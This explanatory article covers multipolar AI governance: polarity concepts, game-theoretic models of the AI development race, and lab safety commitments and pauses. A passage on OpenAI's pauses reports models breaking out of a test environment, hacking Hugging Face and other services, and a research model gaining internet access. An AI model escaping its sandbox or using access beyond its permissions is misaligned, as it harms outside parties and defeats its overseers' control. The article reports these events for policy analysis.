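# Multipolar AI Governance: Institutions for Several Powerful AI Systems and Developers

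## What a multipolar AI world is

Multipolar AI governance is the design of laws, treaties and other institutions for a world in which several actors have very powerful artificial intelligence and none can dictate to the rest. The actors may be companies, states or the AI systems themselves. Some economists and political scientists argue that rules and plans for one dominant AI developer are not enough when there are several. They criticize both plans that expect or want a single winner and rules that bind one firm at a time.

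Many people who worry about AI plan for a single winner. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes one such plan: slow the race where possible so that research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) can catch up, then get the winning system right. According to the essay, this is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western labs, though this is the essayist's interpretation, not a quotation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* separates two reasons people hold such plans: they think a single winner is more likely, and they think it is safer. Each reason can be disputed separately. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the second, calling concentration of power the greatest risk of all.

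A developer's promise to slow down or hold back a model binds only that developer. Governments can also regulate firm by firm. In July 2026 The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* described the US government as making up rules as it went along to control access to two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol. The economist Li Gan doubts that restraint by a single firm does much. In Gan's model of the race, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Even a pact among many firms can fail to slow the race. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The political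 scientist Ian Bremmer makes a similar argument about states in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026). Bremmer observes that startups already use cheap Chinese models widely, and concludes that regulation by one country is ineffective.

Someone can accept one criticism and reject the other. For example, a person who expects a single winner eventually may still think that firm-by-firm rules will fail until then.

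### Singleton, unipolar, multipolar

The vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. No state or international body today comes close to being a singleton.

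Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent computer that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce on one another. A singleton may contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among these. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

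Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts unipolar and multipolar outcomes. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level, gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it to establish a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligent systems compete and no single agent takes over the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make. For states, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

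Bostrom wrote about a world after superintelligence, but policy writers now also apply "unipolar" and "multipolar" to the present. In their use, the world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive AI power, and multipolar if several do and none can dictate to the rest. Scholars of international relations call a world with two powers bipolar. But the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), citing the same chapter of Bostrom's, notes that some writers call any world with more than one power multipolar, which would include a world with two AI powers.

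Whether a world is unipolar or multipolar doesn't determine how humans fare in it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, illustrates this with chimpanzees, which have no power even though no single human or institution rules the world. Many AI systems of similar strength, competing and bargaining with each other, could leave humans without power as surely as one system could.

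### Developers, states and AI systems

The number of powers differs depending on whether one counts developers, states or AI systems. Suppose a single company drives every rival out of business and then runs millions of copies of one model, which haggle, trade and probe one another's defences on behalf of customers whose interests clash. The world is then unipolar among developers, but whether the copies are many actors or one depends on how they behave towards each other rather than on how many there are. They are many if each copy serves its own user, but they may amount to one if their shared training leads them to act towards a common end. Bostrom allows that agents who have come to hold the same values can together make up a singleton.

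Suppose instead that the United States and China each merge all their laboratories into one national project. Each country's regulator would then oversee a single developer, and there would be no competition between domestic developers to regulate. The rivalry between the two states would continue, perhaps more fiercely. A domestic licensing law, even one that worked well, would not restrain that rivalry, and a treaty that did would not govern how millions of AI copies deal with one another.

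In reality, more actors are involved than in either example. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and argues that none of them can coordinate AI development alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the worry about several developers rests on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for each developer, and only their order matters.

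| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether it expects B to restrain itself (4 against 3) or to race (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. If only A promises restraint, the result is the top right-hand cell, the worst one for A, while a rule that binds both leads to mutual restraint in the top left.

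An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who acts. A developer that speeds up bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe, so it ignores the part that falls on others. Gan calls this ignored part the hazard externality.

The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, which is open to dispute. If each developer decides that racing ahead of a restrained rival is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, not 4, then restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, while racing remains the best reply to racing. Each side then needs only assurance that the other is holding back, so reliable inspection might be enough, without the penalties that the original game requires. Whether developers face the original dilemma therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe their own speed to be.

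The players in a multipolar world can be AI systems and human groups, not only companies. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) discusses Salib and Goldstein's argument that, with several of each, the default is often a many-sided prisoner's dilemma that ends in conflict unless there are strong mechanisms for cooperation or trust.

### How many poles there are in December 2026

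A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are between five and about a dozen, depending on how close to that level a developer must be to count.

The five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

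The main Chinese contenders are Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Estimates of their lag vary. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models in general three to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months between one Chinese and one American model, and Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could reach nine months. Other developers include Mistral, a French company that The Economist calls Europe's best model maker, and Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

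The gap between the two countries looks much wider in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the common unit of comparison, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 for early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that China is limited by its supply of chips rather than electricity, and that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

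Still, comparing individual sites is a poor way to compare two countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, including imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. Horinger amounts to less than 2% of that. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times more computing power for training than China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

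There are several AI developers but only two state powers in AI, one stronger than the other. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) calls the contest between Washington and Beijing "bipolar" and complains that the rest of the world has little say in it. The AI systems in use are many copies of perhaps a dozen model families, and none of them controls the others.

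The count of developers is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, rivals can depend on each other for computing power. Epoch AI lists the xAI side of SpaceX as the owner of the data center Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Second, the index ranks only public models, but companies also have internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a model of two firms that the longer new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond.

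### What would turn this into a unipolar world

The most discussed route is a runaway lead. According to *The polarity problem*, this depends on how fast the first advanced system gains power compared with the delay before the second one arrives. The takeoff model in Gan, which follows a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes 18 months from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half about three. In the model, a follower six months behind on the same path has covered only about 29% of the distance when the leader finishes. These figures come from a scenario's assumptions, not measurements, but they show how a lag that matters little today could matter a great deal later.

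A lead must also last long enough for its owner to use it. Bostrom supposed that an agency with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up. The Chinese models lag only slightly despite a sixteenfold disadvantage in computing, which suggests that catching up has been fairly easy so far. One likely reason is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Openness also helps followers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged that it may make a small group less likely to monopolize AI's benefits, while also making the race tighter. American companies are now building defences against distillation, and chips may limit followers more than they have so far. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

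A government could also make the world unipolar by taking over its country's AI laboratories. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* lists a monopoly over AI development among the things that make a singleton more likely, and a state that nationalised its laboratories would create such a monopoly within its borders. This would make the world unipolar only if no other state had laboratories near the frontier.

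The last route is agreement. *Superintelligence* considers how a multipolar world might later unite by treaty. By Bostrom's definition, a world authority would be a singleton if it could halt any developer, control the main features of its domain and put down every challenge to its rule, even if it were democratic. A treaty that capped one kind of training run and allowed its members to leave would not create one. Anyone who rejects plans for a single winner but wants a rule that binds every developer therefore has to decide how much power to give its enforcer.

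## Why restraint by one developer does little

The economic argument against relying on one firm's restraint starts from three premises:

1. Each developer gains from reaching a new level of capability before its rivals.
2. A catastrophe at any one developer would ruin the business of all of them.
3. A developer that speeds up ignores the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that falls on the others.

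Each developer therefore goes faster than they would all choose together. If one of three equal companies speeds up, it keeps the whole gain from arriving earlier but bears only a third of the three companies' losses in a catastrophe. This can happen even if the companies are careful and believe the danger is real. Even companies that care only about profit, and not about harm to the public, would want a slower race, provided that everyone slowed.

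How much one firm's restraint achieves depends on how its rivals respond. If they hold back as much as it does, its restraint could be enough. If they carry on, or speed up to take its place, its restraint achieves very little. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists difficult enforcement among five conditions that together produce this kind of coordination failure, and finds all five in AI development. It doesn't estimate how much faster the race goes or how much one firm could change, but Li Gan's model gives numbers for both.

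### How Gan's model works

Gan follows three labs through the takeoff, from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists. A lab at full speed gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Each lab chooses its capability research share once and keeps to it. The safety share stays at 5%, so any computing power a lab withdraws from capability research goes to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose.

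Capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It grows at a rate equal to research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the rate. Productivity increases tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top because better models help build their successors.

From these assumptions Gan derives the number of months, T, that a lab needs if it puts a share x of its compute into capability research. With Gan's numbers filled in, the formula is:

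2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here 18 is the length of the takeoff in months at full speed, and 12 is the number of months research capacity takes to double. Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%. The square root is √2, or 1.414, and the bracket on the right is 2.828 − 1, or 1.828. Multiplying the two and adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 to the power 1.842, so T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the share lengthens the takeoff by only about four months, because a slower lab has more computing power at each later stage than a faster lab had when it reached that stage. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, a lab would have to cut its research share to about 0.06%.

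The danger has two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use carries some risk every month, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries risk for each step up the scale, which Gan calls step hazard. Safety knowledge shrinks both. The hazard at any moment is:

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which makes 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

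Slowing down therefore gives knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, but it also exposes the world for longer to the models already in use. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At a 50% research share, an extra month lowers H by about 0.11 through added knowledge and raises it by nearly 0.03 through exposure. The net value is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month.

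### What makes a lab hurry

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least as high as a hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle has three parts:

hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first part, r, is the discount rate, which reflects the ordinary preference for getting money sooner. Gan puts it at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

The second part, the hazard externality, adds 0.5%. With three labs (N = 3), each counts a third of the hazard its own research creates, so a month of delay must remove three times as much hazard before a lab finds it worth the wait.

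The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value (π = 0.5), and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. At Gan's value for κ, 0.075 a month, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. This adds 7.5%, bringing the total of the three parts to about 8.3%.

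If the labs instead maximized their joint profit by choosing a single research share for everyone, their hurdle would be 0.25%. They would count all of the hazard, and the contest would no longer matter, because one of them gets the prize at any speed. Gan calls this a common rule when it binds every lab. The table shows what happens when each force is present or absent. The 37-month figure comes from the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

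| Forces at work | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

How much of the danger is due to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%.

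### One lab slows down

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06% while the other two remain free to choose theirs, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at 0.06% would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar proportion of the reduction from a common rule. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, its rivals reduce theirs only to 46%, and the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%.

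The rivals slow down because, when one competitor has almost no chance of winning, each rival already has about an even chance at the prize, and a further month's lead is worth slightly less to it. But with three labs, a small cut by one slows the others only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times that value. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

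The comparison favors the common rule by allowing a takeoff of nearly six years, which is hard to imagine while foreign developers stay outside the rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If a common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest catastrophe probability it can achieve in Gan's model is 47%, with a research share of 7.7% and a takeoff of 30 months. A lone lab at a similar share would still achieve less than a third of that improvement, but the improvement is much smaller than with the longer takeoff.

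Adding labs makes the race faster. In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk. With four or five labs, each goes to the maximum of 95%, and the risk is 81%. Gan gives each new lab its own full stock of computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed stock among the firms, and also finds that fragmentation shifts resources towards speed. But Gan's result on research shares depends on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, research shares can fall as labs join, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

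### Publishing everything, or auditing safety

In Gan's model, the race slows without any limit on speed if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all labs work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Sharing also removes the hazard externality, because a lab's research now brings forward everyone's arrival in the same proportion as it raises everyone's danger, and each lab therefore faces the same trade-off between time and risk as the industry. The labs slow to the coordinated share of 0.06%.

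Real publication falls well short of this because labs publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some of their research private. Foreign rivals also read what American labs publish. Gan treats the danger as misalignment, so the model leaves out anyone who might misuse the findings.

The White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, doesn't slow the race in the model, since the hurdle stays at 8.3%. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The labs would respond by racing harder, with 75% of their compute in capability research, and the risk would fall to 53.6%. A common rule on research with the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%. Audits might instead make safety research more productive, but the labs would again speed up, which would cancel between a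 quarter and a third of the gain.

Gan judges the accord unfavourably, but the 53.6% figure is lower than the 57% that results when one lab almost entirely gives up capability research. By these figures, a large increase in safety work by everyone does more good than near-total restraint by one lab, but the accord doesn't require such an increase.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Four of its numbers come from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under a regime that caps the danger each company may create, and the three companies. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan assumes most of the rest, including the growth of compute, the equal split between state and step hazard,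 the size of the prize and the discount rate.

The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan sets the contest sensitivity, κ, so that 50% is the labs' best choice. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs race this hard, and the 7.5% attributed to the contest is only the part that discounting and the externality don't explain. The exercise does show that if labs race at 50% and a month of delay is worth as much as Gan calculates, then something much stronger than discounting and the externality must be driving them.

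A lower estimate of the danger shrinks the results but doesn't reverse them. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the hazard externality.

The calibration fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no lab gains by departing alone. A short takeoff concentrates the same risk in fewer months, so moving through it faster avoids more exposure. This failure matters because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of this period range from 9 to 18 months. The calibration also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, if the risk under the capped regime is above about 49%, or if state hazard makes up more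 than about 79% of the total.

The labs could still race despite these failures. In Gan's model, they race at the 95% maximum when κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff is shortened to 12 months.

A more serious objection to the conclusion is that extra time might not make AI safer. If safety research produced no useful results, each extra month would only add exposure to risk, and labs would not want to slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. Someone who doubts that alignment research will make steady progress can therefore reject the case for slowing down without disputing the claims about competition.

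### When rivals can see a firm stop

In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once, so none can observe a rival and react. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study firms that can, and in that setting a credible commitment by one firm may slow the others.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. In the model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, and a firm that stops continues to profit from what it has already built. If one firm stops and the other sees it, the second can still gain by continuing, but its rival is no longer advancing, and each further step risks everything the second firm has. Beyond a certain level of technology, the risk outweighs the gain, so the second firm stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it is willing to stop. If both firms see each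 other's decisions immediately, the technology does not pass that level in any equilibrium. The argument extends to more than two firms, as long as each sees the others stop.

This is an exception to the claim that one firm's restraint does little, but it has limits. Below the critical level of technology, the remaining firm prefers to continue alone, so stopping early doesn't make the rival stop at once. The effect also depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, every equilibrium has this outcome. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm. Each firm then loses little by waiting, so it would rather let the other stop first, and an equilibrium in which both stop immediately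 can disappear until detection becomes faster still.

Unlike *Racing to Ruin*, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms resume after a pause, as real AI companies can. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that tends to grow with the gap. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

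The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant level of danger that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing danger:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both at the pace of safety.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
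- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

So greater danger makes cooperation easier, as do faster safety research and more patient firms. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples illustrates the middle case. In it, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. One firm starts slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold, and slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both remain safe permanently. If the rival plans to race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.3448 by racing on. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race. Whether restraint is worthwhile for the leader therefore depends on what the rival plans to do next, which the leader can't determine by slowing down.

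Secrecy can make pacing harder to sustain. A firm that hides its new capabilities for a time L can build an undetected lead of (1 − g)L. When the danger is moderate, pacing remains an equilibrium only if L is below a certain limit. When the danger is high enough, pacing remains an equilibrium for any L, but so does racing from the start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

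Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Gan partly about facts. They treat the danger as coming only from the most advanced firm, so a follower's research adds none until the follower takes the lead. In Gan's model, every lab adds danger, so the labs that continue still add to it after one stops. Gan acknowledges that letting labs observe and respond to one another could change the results.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

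Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise on February 24, 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

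Anthropic's explanation nearly repeats the economic argument, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right. A company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has a strong incentive to explain itself this way, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave two other reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements on its own.

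Anthropic replaced the promise with conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can show strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it does. Under the first promise, Anthropic would act much like the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, who waits for the follower to catch up. The second has the difficulty from *Racing to Ruin*, because if every company promises to be careful once the others have shown that they are, none has to go first.

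There is some evidence that one developer's example can influence others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its original Responsible Scaling Policy, though a written policy is much easier to adopt than a halt in training. By dropping its promise, Anthropic may also have damaged the trust that such influence depends on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

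### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

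Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. On August 14, it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

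The two pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop alone, but they are weak evidence against the economic argument. OpenAI was reacting to failures in its own systems, and much of the harm from a repeat would fall on OpenAI itself, so the hazard externality was smaller than usual. The pauses were also short, and with Gan's value for κ, arriving two weeks late lowers a lab's odds against each rival by only about 4%. OpenAI also did not promise to stay stopped until others joined it, so we can infer little from Anthropic's decision to carry on about how rivals would respond to a long and credible commitment.

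Many lab employees believe that such a commitment would fail. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to support an international effort, on the grounds that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Their chief executives have said that they would slow down if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he said "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they mean it, proof that the others have slowed might be enough to make each lab slow down too. In Gan's model it wouldn't be, because each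 lab would still gain by speeding up.

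## Whether fewer developers would be safer

If competition makes developers hurry, having fewer competitors might make them safer. Gan's calculations support this. But mergers can also change how much the remaining developers know about each other, how hostile they are and how much each can spend, and these changes can affect safety as much as the number of developers does.

### A race between skill and caution

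*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of the problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

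A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × se/µ. But if it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

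s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions and there is no risk.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but reducing safety raises its chance of winning by just as much.

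The risk in this formula depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging the American and Chinese companies into two national projects might not reduce the danger if the projects hated each other more than the companies do now. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but also building trust between them, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

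The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table shows the results of the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for two and five teams, still with µ = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

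Development is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks that a team unsure of its strength lacks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead if the runner-up is close behind.

More teams mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues did not think this was a good reason to split teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's abilities.

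The result about information seems to conflict with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The two models differ in what teams can do with the information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points out that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model decide only once. They can use what they know about a rival to judge how much risk to take, but they can't slow down when the rival does. Real developers can do both, so more openness about capabilities could help or hurt, depending on whether they are trying to beat each other or to keep an agreement.

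### Speed and safety from one budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a team down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. But it has less left for safety, so its AGI would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

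Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

The model also has a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. Below that size, they expect to benefit.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and a catastrophe costs every firm 60, including any that stayed out of the race. With two equal firms and a 20% risk of catastrophe, each has a 40% chance of building AGI safely, so it expects to gain 40 and lose 12, a net gain of 28. With five equal firms and a 40% risk, each has only a 12% chance, so it expects to gain 12 and lose 24, a net loss of 12. All five would be better off if nobody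 built AGI. But suppose one firm leaves and the risk falls only to 35%. That firm gives up its chance of building AGI and still expects to lose 21, more than the 12 it would expect to lose by staying. Leaving would be better only if it brought the risk below 20%.

The economist Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, explains the decision in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Since a catastrophe would hit the firms anyway, Dziuda says, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology, and why they ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, not only out of public spirit.

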